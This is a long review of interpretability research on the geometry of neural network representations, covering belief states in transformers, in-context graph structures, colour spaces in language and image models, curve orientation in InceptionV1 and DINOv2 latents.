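Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next symbol. The network saw only symbols, never the states or the rules. For each input sequence of up to ten symbols, the researchers calculated the correct belief $b$ and recorded the final-layer activation $a$. They then used linear regression to find the $W$ and $c$ that gave the best fit to

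$$b \approx Wa + c.$$

When they plotted the beliefs that this map predicted from the activations, the fractal appeared.

Controls tested whether the regression had imposed the shape itself. Fitting the map on 20% of the data and testing it on the other 80% gave a similar picture and a similar error. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the regression put every activation near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

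The gaps in the fractal are beliefs that no sequence leads to. Every point in the triangle is a set of three probabilities, so these gaps have a definite meaning, unlike the gaps between weekdays. The study included no interventions, so it is unknown whether the network would treat an activation placed in a gap as the corresponding belief.

In this process, each belief gives a different prediction for the next symbol, so the fractal might only reflect the network's output. In a second process, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol prediction. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. If the observer knows where a group of three starts, the second bit is equally unpredictable whether the first was 0 or 1, but the first bit determines how the third depends on the second. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network matched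 distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The regression succeeded only on the activations of all layers together. The final layer can discard distinctions that make no difference to the next symbol.

Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without storing beliefs in this linear form. They also note that they did not test whether their networks use the beliefs to calculate the next ones. Their processes had at most five states. Realistic text would involve more states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs somehow.

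### A bell curve inferred from examples

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) looked for something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model trained in the ordinary way. Their prompts were lists of whole numbers, such as "533,460,689,432", drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a given mean and standard deviation. The model has a single token for every number up to 999, so its predictions after each comma form a histogram over possible next numbers. After about 100 numbers, the histogram closely matched the bell curve.

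Activations at the commas formed a smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The two curves were perpendicular. A linear classifier distinguished the nine means with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs of larger means, so no single direction represents "larger mean".

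Shifting an activation along both the mean curve and the standard deviation curve also did not correctly give the activation for a new mean and a new standard deviation together. Composition as addition, one of the two properties that Olah considers fundamental to linearity, therefore seems to fail for these two quantities.

In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest a mean of 700. The mean of the model's predictions soon reached 700, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations passed through a region that represents broad distributions, which is reasonable when the evidence suddenly changes, instead of just moving along the curve of means through 400, 500 and 600. Uncertainty about the weekday, by contrast, mostly moved Llama's activations towards the centre of the ring.

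The researchers then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Steering in a straight line made the predictions much too broad by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along a curve through the average activations for the intermediate means kept the standard deviation close to 100. Steering along a curve fitted to the probes' directions worked only between means of about 300 and 500.

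Straight-line steering changes the spread of the predictions when the aim was to change only the mean. The resulting broad predictions are not necessarily unnatural, since the model also produced broad predictions itself after the switch. Curved steering gives a single bell curve around 500 rather than humps at 300 and 700, a sensible intermediate answer of the kind the weekday ring lacks. However, the curve already passed through the average activation for 500, so a mean left out of the fit would be a harder test. The intervention is also in the last layer, so, like the weekday steering at layer 28, it does not test whether earlier layers calculate with the curve.

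### Words that take the shape of a graph

A prompt can also define relations between words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4×4 grid. Without telling Llama-3.1-8B about the grid, they prompted it with a random walk over the grid, a list of words in which each is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. They then averaged the recent activations for each word at layer 26 and plotted the top two principal components. As the walk grew longer, the words' positions in the plot came to match the grid. When the prompt instead listed pairs of neighbours from a ring of words, the plot showed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26, matching their positions in the ring used for the prompt.

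To measure the fit, Park and colleagues used the *Dirichlet energy*,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues inferred that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

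They also put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The usual ring of days remained in the first two principal components, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new order, even though a plot of the first two components would have shown only the usual one.

A preliminary intervention replaced the last word's coordinates in the top three components with those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 77% of the time on the ring and 68% on the grid, compared with 20% and 17% without the change.

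Wurgaft and colleagues took the 5×5 grid on which they steered from this task, and they also tested a 9×9 cylinder. On both, distances along the fitted surface correlated with distances between outputs at 0.99, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder. The grid's surface bulges like part of a sphere because a random walk visits the inner words more often than those at the edge. As with the weekdays, the predicted position jumped under straight-line steering but not under manifold steering. Because the words are as discrete as weekdays, these smooth transitions do not show that a point between "apple" and "bird" has a meaning.

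### A map or a by-product?

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model predicts the next word with an *induction circuit* rather than by using the grid as a map. The circuit has two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information to each word about the one before it. Induction heads use this to find what followed the current word earlier in the text, and predict it again. Successive words in a walk are always neighbours, so this copying gives valid answers without a map.

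Copying could also produce the grid. If each word's vector $e_i$ picks up the average of its neighbours, it becomes

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours. On a ring of perpendicular vectors of equal length, this gives adjacent words a cosine similarity of 0.67, words two steps apart 0.17, and all other pairs 0. Arditi applied the formula once to 16 random vectors, and their top two principal components showed a clear 4×4 grid.

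Switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B supported this account. The unmodified model put about 90% of its probability on valid neighbours. Switching off 32 random heads lowered this only to 85%. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, it fell to 30% and the grid broke up. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, it fell to 40% even though the grid remained, which is the most damaging result for Park and colleagues' interpretation.

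Arditi's plots of single activations also suggest that some of the points between words reflect the previous word in the walk. When "math" followed "plane", its activation lay between the averages for the two words. Arditi acknowledges that previous-token heads do not fully explain the grid, because they work from the start of the prompt but the grid takes many words to appear.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the model's predictions depend on the grid's part of the activation. Erasing three dimensions that held most of it lowered the probability assigned to valid neighbours from 89% to 70%, while erasing three random dimensions had no effect. So the grid does influence the predictions. But the experiment does not show that the model uses the grid as a map, because if the grid consists of information about neighbouring words,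 erasing it could hurt the predictions by disrupting the copying.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that the model both copies and represents the whole graph. They took the activation at the last word of a grid walk and inserted it into a ring walk that ended in the same word. In late layers, this transferred the preference for the grid's neighbours almost completely, even for pairs that never occurred in the ring walk. This is weak evidence that the model represents the whole graph, because a late activation already contains the prediction from the grid walk, however the model arrived at it.

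The steering experiment is more informative. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations produced 45% of the full shift towards the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. But pairs that had not appeared in the ring walk were much harder to steer, which would be surprising if the model had switched to a map of the grid.

A model with a map of the graph should also be able to answer questions that it can't answer by copying from the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models reliably continued a walk, but struggled to name a valid next word when an instruction and some formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. Their activations reflected the graph about equally well in both cases. In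 a second task, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it. Accuracy was about 40% on the 4×4 grid. When the prompt listed the words' coordinates instead of the walk, some models exceeded 75%, so they could learn the rule but often failed to apply it to a grid they had inferred.

Solved examples from other walks did not help much in Lepori and colleagues' tests, but *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports in its title that such examples can work. In its questions, the model must name words two steps from a starting word. Words that appeared two steps before or after the starting word in the walk are excluded, so copying alone should not be enough.

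## Colour in language models and vision models

A network can learn about colour from text, images or both, so colour is a good test of whether a concept takes the same shape whatever the training data. Two networks' representations of colour could be similar in three ways. The distances between colours could be similar, so that orange is closer to red than to blue in both. The shapes could be similar, for example if both networks arrange the hues in a closed ring. The networks could also use that shape in the same way to produce their outputs. Similar distances don't guarantee a similar shape. For example, two clumps, one of warm colours and one of cool, would match human judgements of distance better than chance without forming a ring.

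### Perceptual colour space

People see colours vary in hue, lightness and saturation. Hue runs in a circle from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Lightness runs from black to white, and saturation from grey to vivid. The Munsell system arranges standard colour chips along these three dimensions. CIELAB instead describes each colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Distances in CIELAB roughly match how different two colours look, and a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable.

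No ordinary space exactly matches human judgements of colour difference. *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (2025) uses an unusual kind of distance to account for diminishing returns, where a large colour difference looks smaller than the sum of the small steps that make it up.

### Colour words in text-only models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early language models trained only on text. They used an existing survey in which 51 people named the colours of 330 Munsell chips. For each of the 18 most common colour words, they averaged the CIELAB positions of the chips people had given that name. They also averaged each model's activations for the word over short sentences, such as "the skirt is red".

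They then ranked the pairs of colours by similarity in each space and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. The highest score in any set-up was 0.33, for RoBERTa when given only the colour word. A τ of 0.24 means that the two rankings agree on which of two pairs is more similar about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

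The match is real but loose, and most of it did not require a large model. FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors, also scored 0.23. The agreement came from broad groups, such as violet with purple, lavender and pink, not from a consistent order within them. This is evidence of similar distances but not of a hue circle.

Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from activations to the chips' CIELAB positions. For BERT, the share of variation it explained was 0.76 higher than for a map fitted to shuffled colours. But each chip's vector was an average of the vectors for the words people had used for it, and the held-out chips mixed the same 18 words as the training chips. BERT's vectors have 1,024 entries, so a linear map can send 18 words to almost any 18 places. The survey responses then determine the positions in between, so even unrelated vectors would probably score well. Vectors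 built from simple counts of which words occur near each colour word scored 0.70–0.72.

### Hex codes in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues looked directly for the shape of colour representations in Llama-3.1-8B, using about 900 prompts that stated a hex code and ended "is for the color". A hex code is six characters that give the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so FF0000 is pure red. In a PCA plot of the activations for the last word at layer 19, the colours lie along a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. Human colour space has three dimensions, so this two-dimensional surface can match it only partially.

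The researchers tested whether the model uses this surface by steering between average activations, as they had for weekdays. They averaged the activations in each of 5–10 equal ranges of hue and recorded the probabilities of seven colour words from "red" to "purple". These probabilities again changed smoothly along the path.

So this part of the activation affects which colour the model names. The test covers only hue, because each average mixed different degrees of lightness. It also can't show what lies between green and blue, because the seven words did not include "turquoise" or "teal".

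Llama may also have formed its hue circle differently from BERT. A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so Llama could have ordered the prompts from those numbers. BERT was given only words, so it could place "orange" near "red" only because of how people use those words.

### A network that identifies colour chips

In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to recognise which of 1,600 Munsell chips matched the surface of an object in a computer-generated room. The lighting varied, so the same chip could produce quite different colours in the image, and a network had to use the surroundings to correct for this. Training treated every wrong chip as equally wrong, so it did not directly reward placing similar colours close together.

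The researchers averaged each layer's activations for 330 of the chips and measured the distance between every pair. They then used *multidimensional scaling*, which finds coordinates that reproduce a table of distances, and rotated the first three coordinates to fit Munsell space as closely as possible. In DeepCC, a small network with five layers before its output, the fit explained 66% of the variation for the raw input, 63% at the first layer and 91% at the fourth. By the fourth layer, the chips formed an almost perfect hue circle, with vivid colours further from the centre and lightness as a third dimension. An untrained copy of the network fitted worse at every layer.

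Four other architectures did not develop this shape. Their best fit at any layer was 53%, yet they were better at the task, with a median accuracy of 85–100% compared with 75% for DeepCC. A network can therefore recognise colours very well without arranging them as people do. Goodfire cites the study as support for the view that image models represent colours on smooth surfaces ordered by hue, saturation and lightness, but this describes only one of the five architectures tested. Flachot and colleagues compared shapes and did not steer the networks, so it is unknown whether DeepCC depends on its hue circle.

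### Colour coordinates in image generators

Most text-to-image models work on compressed images rather than directly on pixels. An autoencoder compresses each patch of an image into a short vector, the generator gradually turns random noise into such vectors, and the autoencoder's decoder converts them into an image. *The Latent Color Subspace* (Pach, Bader and colleagues, 2026) studies the vectors used by FLUX.1, a model from Black Forest Labs.

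They encoded 400 images of a single plain colour and averaged the patch vectors of each. Three principal components accounted for 100% of the variation. The first ran from dark to light, and the other two held a hue circle with grey at its centre. Together they formed roughly a bicone, two cones joined at the base with black at one tip and white at the other. The researchers fitted this solid using only eight reference colours: black, white and six pure hues. A point's lightness $l$ is its position along the black–white axis, from 0 to 1, and its angle around the axis gives the hue. If the point lies at distance $r$ from the axis, its saturation is

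$$s = \frac{r}{R\,(1 - |2l - 1|)},$$

where $R$ is the radius at the widest part for that hue. The denominator shrinks to zero at both tips, because a colour close to black or white has little room to be vivid.

Much of this layout would appear even if the autoencoder only copied the pixel values. The amounts of red, green and blue in a colour are three numbers, so all possible colours fill a cube. When that cube stands on its black corner, white is at the top and the six pure hues form a zigzag ring around the middle. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce images, so three dimensions of colour are much less surprising here than a hue circle in a language model.

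The interventions are more informative. FLUX.1 produces an image in 50 steps. At step 9, Pach and colleagues shifted the colour coordinates of the patches towards a target colour, then let FLUX.1 finish the image.

| Colour instruction | Correct colour in a standard test | Average hue error on plain images, 51 target colours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 88° |
| Colour in the prompt | 79% | 24° |
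| Shifted coordinates, no colour in the prompt | 72% | 8° |

Most of the 51 targets lay between the eight reference colours, and the generator still produced roughly the intended hue, so points between the references are meaningful here. The generator also adapted the rest of the scene. When the researchers recoloured a crystal ball, its reflection on the table changed colour too.

The fitted bicone is approximate. When the researchers used it to read colours from finished images, the average error was 7–12 on a refined version of the CIELAB distance, a difference that is easy to see. They found a similar layout in three other autoencoders, from Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a circular correlation of −0.69 between an image's hue and its angle in the corresponding plane. The correlation is negative because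 the two angles run in opposite directions.

Images of a single colour cannot show how the autoencoder stores colour together with everything else in a photograph. In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore used natural images and five autoencoders from the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families. They approximated each encoder with a matrix and found the image patterns to which it responded most strongly. In all five, these patterns included brightness and two opponent-colour directions, similar to the red–green and blue–yellow axes of human vision.

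Adding a small constant to one entry of every patch vector changed only the colour of the decoded image, but larger constants also altered edges and textures. So colour shares its directions with other information, and treating them as three pure colour coordinates is accurate only for small shifts or plain images. Even so, steering with these directions and correcting for the overlap raised FLUX's accuracy on one set of numerically specified colours from 6% to 81%.

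### Comparing images with text

These studies mostly compare each network with human colour space rather than with another network. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, Abdou and colleagues ran a preliminary test of VisualBERT and VideoBERT, which were trained on pictures or video as well as text. For colour words, these models matched human judgements about as well as text-only models did.

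UKP Lab's *Emergence of the Color Manifold in Qwen2.5-VL* examined colour in images given to a more recent model that accepts both pictures and text. On held-out images, a circle fitted the activations for different hues better than a semicircle or a straight line. The circle scored 0.92 on plain images and 0.94 on textured ones, while the semicircle scored 0.80 on both. But in cross-validation on the training images, the semicircle fitted better than the circle both times, so the evidence for a closed ring is mixed.

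The steering test in the same notebook cannot show whether the model uses its representation of colour. The test moves an activation 85% of the way from blue to red, then reads the colour with a linear decoder that already fits every image perfectly. That decoder has to return 85% red and 15% blue, regardless of what the model would do with the activation.

The studies establish rough agreement on colour distances across text and images, although the other four architectures in Flachot and colleagues' study show that this agreement is not universal. A hue circle has appeared in both kinds of network, which is evidence of a loosely similar shape. Nobody in these studies aligned a circle from text with one from images to check, for example, whether the distance between yellow and green is the same in both. There is less evidence that the two kinds of network use their colour representations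 in similar ways. Changing the colour coordinates changes the output in both Llama and FLUX.1, but Llama turns them into a word and FLUX.1 turns them into pixels, and no experiment here shows that the steps in between have anything in common.

### Continuous colours and separate names

Colour suits the continuity tests that Gupta and colleagues ran on representations of weekdays. There are other hues between any two hues, and most have a hex code, so a researcher can compare an artificial activation halfway between green and blue with the activation for a real colour halfway between them. If both have the same effect on later layers, the space between the green and blue activations is meaningful.

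Checking the output for steps, as in the weekday experiments, would give results that are harder to interpret. Llama is prompted for a colour word, so even a model with a perfectly continuous hue circle would have to switch from "green" to "blue" somewhere. Prompting for a finer answer than a name, such as the amount of blue in the colour, would reduce this problem.

A network might favour a few hues even without words. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) applied sparse coding, the older method on which SAEs build, to the colours in natural scenes. With six directions, the model picked out red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. With more directions, it divided the colours more finely, much as languages do when they add colour words. If a language model had plateaus at red, green, blue and yellow, they could therefore come from the statistics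 of colour in the world as well as from English vocabulary.

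## Curve orientation in an image classifier

The orientation of a curve is continuous and circular, like hue. An arc that bulges upwards bulges downwards after half a turn and looks the same again after a full turn. Researchers can draw an arc at any angle, so they can test any point on the circle, not just a few named values. Between 2020 and 2026, they described one network's representation of orientation in terms of single neurons, then SAE latents, and finally one 16-dimensional block of directions. These descriptions of the activity itself are mostly consistent, but they differ on whether the network has many curve detectors or a single representation of orientation.

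The network is InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014 to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neurons at every position on a grid over the image. An activation here is the list of values that one layer's neurons take at one position.

### Ten neurons

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b, each of which responds to curves in one band of orientations. The neuron they examined most closely was active in about 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The images that activated it most strongly were nearly all curves at the neuron's preferred orientation. Curves about 45° away from that orientation left it near its threshold, and curves further away pushed it well below.

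Photographs have no labels for orientation or radius, so the researchers also drew synthetic curves, varied their orientation and curvature, and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. Some of these drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Responses varied greatly with orientation but little with colour or radius. Tightly curved arcs activated a neuron over a wider range of angles because they contain more orientations (a full circle contains all of them). Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift an activation by several standard deviations, so the responses were not perfectly smooth.

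The researchers used a *radial tuning curve* to show the whole family at once. Direction from the centre of the plot gives the orientation of the drawn arc, and distance gives the strength of the neuron's response. A neuron that responds to one band of orientations appears as a petal. The ten petals point in different directions and together cover most of the circle, but they leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Some of the missing orientations activate "double curve" neurons, which respond to two quite different angles.

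*Curve Circuits* (2021), by the same group, traces how the network builds these neurons. Earlier layers detect edges, then lines and small curves, and mixed3b combines these into larger curves. The ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of one circuit. One of the researchers set the weights of a similar network by hand, and its neurons responded to synthetic curves much as those in the original network do. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the handmade network has about 50,000 parameters and handles colours and textures less well than the original.

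### Latents in the gaps

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same network and repeated the test with synthetic curves. Some latents closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to orientations that no single neuron responded to. The network therefore represented those orientations using combinations of neurons.

One of the double curve neurons split mainly into three latents. Two responded to a single curve each, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an SAE error, and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double latent's maximum activation fell and the two single latents' maximum activations rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that which detectors an SAE finds depends partly on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses.

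These were early results, and Gorton presented them as examples rather than a systematic survey. The mixed3b layer processes its input in parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the SAE covered only the branch where the curve neurons are concentrated. In a later SAE trained on all the branches, even the most concentrated latents had only about 80% of their weight in that branch.

### Rotated copies

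Many latents at different angles might be one feature in different positions. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton built a method to detect this. It adapts the crosscoder that researchers used on Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts. A *group crosscoder* covers several transformed versions of an image instead of several layers.

Gorton used 32 versions of each image, made up of 16 rotations, 22.5° apart, and their mirror images. The encoder receives only the activation for the original image, but the decoder has to predict the activations for all 32 versions. Each latent therefore has 32 decoder directions, one per version. If two latents detect the same shape at different angles, they have the same list of directions in a shifted order. Gorton tried all 32 reorderings for each pair of latents and took the best match as their similarity. A map based on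 these similarities separated families such as curves and corners more clearly than a similar map of ordinary SAE latents.

The 32 directions of a single latent also show its symmetry. A curve latent's direction recurs only after a full turn, while a line latent's recurs after 180° because a straight line looks the same upside down. This establishes that the curve latents are rotated versions of one another, but not that the network treats them as one feature.

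### One block for every orientation

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), most of them at Goodfire, argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that curve orientation is one feature. They trained a block-sparse featurizer, which is similar to an SAE but has small subspaces as its units, and gave each block 16 dimensions. One block was active for curves at every orientation, so it covers the whole circle on a radial plot, while the neurons and SAE latents appear as separate petals.

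A block contributes a vector to the reconstruction, and that vector changes as the drawn curve turns. The researchers recorded it at 1,800 orientations $\theta$ and split it into Fourier modes:

$$m(\theta) = \bar{m} + \sum_{\omega \geq 1} \left( a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta \right)$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average, and $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are fixed directions that span a plane. As the curve makes one full turn, the part of $m(\theta)$ in the first plane goes round its loop once, the part in the second twice, and the part in the third three times. These three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. They are Fourier features of an angle, built in the same way as the ones language models have for numbers.

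Every point on this loop comes from a drawing of a real curve, so the loop has no gaps like those between the weekdays. The higher modes also make it ripple, like Haiku's curve for character counts.

### Opposite curves

The second mode has the same value for a curve and for the same curve turned by 180°, because

$$\cos 2(\theta + 180^\circ) = \cos(2\theta + 360^\circ) = \cos 2\theta,$$

and likewise for the sine. A curve at 30° and one at 210° both sit at 60° on the second loop. They are on opposite sides of the first loop, so the block as a whole still distinguishes them. A neuron that read only the second mode would not, and its response would repeat every half turn.

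Fel and colleagues use this to explain an older observation. They write that some families of curve neurons wrap at 180° instead of 360° because they read from the second mode. The explanation works mathematically but probably does not apply to curve detectors. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe features that wrap at 180°, but attribute this to the symmetry of what the features detect. Edges and lines have that symmetry but curves do not, which agrees with Gorton's result.

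The "echoes" that Cammarata and colleagues found in two earlier layers may be a better match. Curve neurons in those layers respond strongly at one orientation and weakly at the opposite one. A mixture of the first two modes would produce this pattern. For example, $\cos\theta + 1.5\cos 2\theta$ is 2.5 at 0°, −1.5 at 90° and 0.5 at 180°, so a ReLU leaves a large bump at 0° and a small one at 180°. The ten neurons in mixed3b have no echoes. Fel and colleagues did not test which neurons depend on which mode.

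### Could the higher modes be an artefact?

Some variance in the second and third modes is not by itself evidence of structure, because with 1,800 measurements, 900 modes can reproduce any response exactly, including pure noise. Fel and colleagues therefore needed to know how much variance the higher modes would hold if the block represented only a plain circle.

They kept only the first mode of the network's response to the curves and passed it through the same trained block. In a second version, they replaced the rest of the response with random noise of the same total size.

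| Share of variance | First mode | Second mode | Third mode | Fourth mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Plain circle | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain circle with noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Noise spreads its variance over hundreds of modes, and the actual second and third modes are more than 300 times larger than the share each mode would get from noise. They also cannot come from the block, because they are even stronger in the network's raw response. Stopping at three modes is arbitrary, though, since the fourth is more than half the size of the third.

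The comparison rules out noise, but not the possibility that the network has a set of separate detectors. Suppose a layer contained only neurons with identical bell-shaped responses, each centred on a different orientation. If the bell has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ radians, the variance in mode $\omega$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2}.$$

A standard deviation of 20° gives the first four modes 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of the variance, very close to the raw response in the table. That width was chosen to fit, but it is plausible, since a neuron's response to a curve 45° from its preferred orientation would be only 8% of its peak. So the higher modes are real, but a ring of ordinary curve detectors would produce roughly the same ones.

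### Many detectors or one shape

Fel and colleagues call the large number of SAE latents "an artifact of the featurizer". This is plausible, because Gorton's results changed with the sparsity penalty. The same claim is harder to make about the ten neurons, because they are part of the network, and *Curve Circuits* explains how each neuron's incoming weights produce its responses. Unlike the entries of a transformer's residual stream, the neurons are also not an arbitrary choice of axes, because a ReLU acts on each one separately.

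It is also unsurprising that one block can cover every orientation, since its sixteen dimensions are enough to give each of the ten neurons its own axis. *Structuring Sparsity* describes the neurons as reading from the curve manifold, but a block's contribution is a pattern of activity across the neurons of its layer, so within that layer the neurons' activity makes up the manifold.

The argument for the block is its simplicity. The featurizer had no labels for orientation, yet training put all the orientations into one unit. The first four modes account for 96% of the block's variance and can be described with at most eight numbers. The block also explains why the detectors form an orderly family and why combinations of neurons cover the gaps. Both facts would be coincidences if we only had a list of separate detectors. But *Curve Circuits* has an explanation for the family too, since ten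 copies of one circuit would respond to ten rotated versions of one shape.

Both descriptions fit the activations, so evidence to decide between them would have to come from later layers. Olah and colleagues found some in the network's weights, which connect later layers in a way that uses orientation. Curve detectors in one layer excite detectors for the same orientation in the next and inhibit those for the opposite orientation. Other neurons combine curves of many orientations, each in the appropriate place, to detect circles or "evolutes" (curves that face away from the middle).

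Those weights do not show whether later layers use individual detectors or the shape. A neuron would get excitation from the same orientation and inhibition from the opposite one if it picked out one detector and used another to suppress false alarms. The same pattern would appear if it read the first Fourier mode, because a cosine is positive at 0° and negative at 180°. Olah and colleagues illustrated the pattern with four detectors 90° apart, chosen because their weights were especially clean. Plotting a neuron's weights against the preferred orientation of every detector it reads from would help separate the two possibilities. A few slow waves in the plot would favour the shape, and isolated spikes would favour individual detectors.

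An intervention would be more convincing. Researchers could keep only the first three modes of the curve activity, which take six numbers to describe, and check whether the circle detectors in the next layer still work. They could then compare the damage with that from keeping only the six most active neurons. They could also move the block's contribution to an orientation in one of the gaps and check whether later neurons respond as they do to a real curve at that angle. Fel and colleagues steered along blocks in an image generator, but they describe everything before that, including the work on InceptionV1, as "purely statistical".

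## Objects, parts and lighting in DINO and image generators

A curve can vary in angle alone, but objects such as a rabbit and a fox, or two pretzels, differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to predict what shape their activations form. Thomas Fel is a first author of two papers that describe this shape differently. The earlier paper, from Harvard's Kempner Institute and several partners, describes a concept as a flat-sided region between a few typical examples. The later one, from Goodfire, describes it as a curved surface.

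### Which latents each task draws on

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without labels. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches and adds five tokens that don't correspond to any patch: a class token, which summarises the image, and four *registers*, which give the network room for global information. The researchers trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on the activations for 1.4 million images. The SAE explained more than 88% of the variation with eight latents active per token.

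DINOv2 does not name objects or estimate distances itself. Developers train a linear read-out on its activations for each task. If the activations are $A \approx ZD$, where $Z$ contains the latents' activity and $D$ their directions, a read-out with weights $W$ gives

$$AW^\top \approx Z\,(DW^\top).$$

A latent's importance for a task is therefore its average activity times its entry in $DW^\top$, which measures how strongly the latent's direction affects the output.

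Classification used the widest range of latents. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents was active almost everywhere except on the animal. These "Elsewhere" latents stop firing when the researchers mask the animal, so they are not background detectors. The researchers interpret them as a kind of negation, meaning that the object is in the image but not at that location. The 2026 conference version of *Into the Rabbit Hull* also allows a simpler reading, that the network spreads evidence about the animal over other patches. Either way, a heat map of such a latent could wrongly suggest that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

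For segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to an object or surface, the top 50 latents all followed object borders. For depth, the researchers blurred, filtered and warped images to see which changes affected the top 100 latents. They found three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes in fine detail such as the blur behind a subject in focus. Many latents responded to more than one of these cues. Hundreds of other latents were active only on the registers, and those the researchers inspected tracked properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur.

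### Where the directions depart from the ideal

In its strict form, the linear representation hypothesis predicts many nearly perpendicular directions, with only a few active at a time. Three latents violated the second condition because they were weakly active across the whole dataset. They indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

The SAE's latents were also more clustered than random directions. They could have been more spread out, since the researchers computed an arrangement of 32,000 directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions in which no two had a cosine similarity above 0.066 in absolute value. The top 100 latents for each task were more alike than random sets of 100 and lay mostly in fewer dimensions. Some pairs, such as the latents for white and black shirts, pointed in nearly opposite directions. Latents that were often active together were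 only slightly more likely to point the same way (a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variation).

Some of this is compatible with linear features. An SAE whose latents can only activate positively needs two opposite latents to represent one axis from black to white. It also puts more latents where activations vary most, as the paper acknowledges. To make the results reproducible, the researchers required each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. The random and optimised directions did not have this requirement, so it may explain some of the clustering.

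A linear probe could identify a patch's exact position in the image up to layer 8, after which its accuracy collapsed. By the last layers, the directions that carried position had shrunk to a plane, as if two coordinates had replaced a separate label for each patch.

Position only partly explains how the patches of one image are arranged. When the researchers coloured each patch by its top three principal components, the colours changed smoothly within objects and followed their outlines, even after they removed the position directions. They concluded that patches might be mixtures of a few landmarks.

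### A sum of mixtures

A *convex mixture* is a weighted average whose weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The mixtures of two points form the segment between them, those of three points form a triangle, and those of more points form a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides. The *Minkowski sum* of two shapes is the set of all points made by adding a point of one shape to a point of the other.

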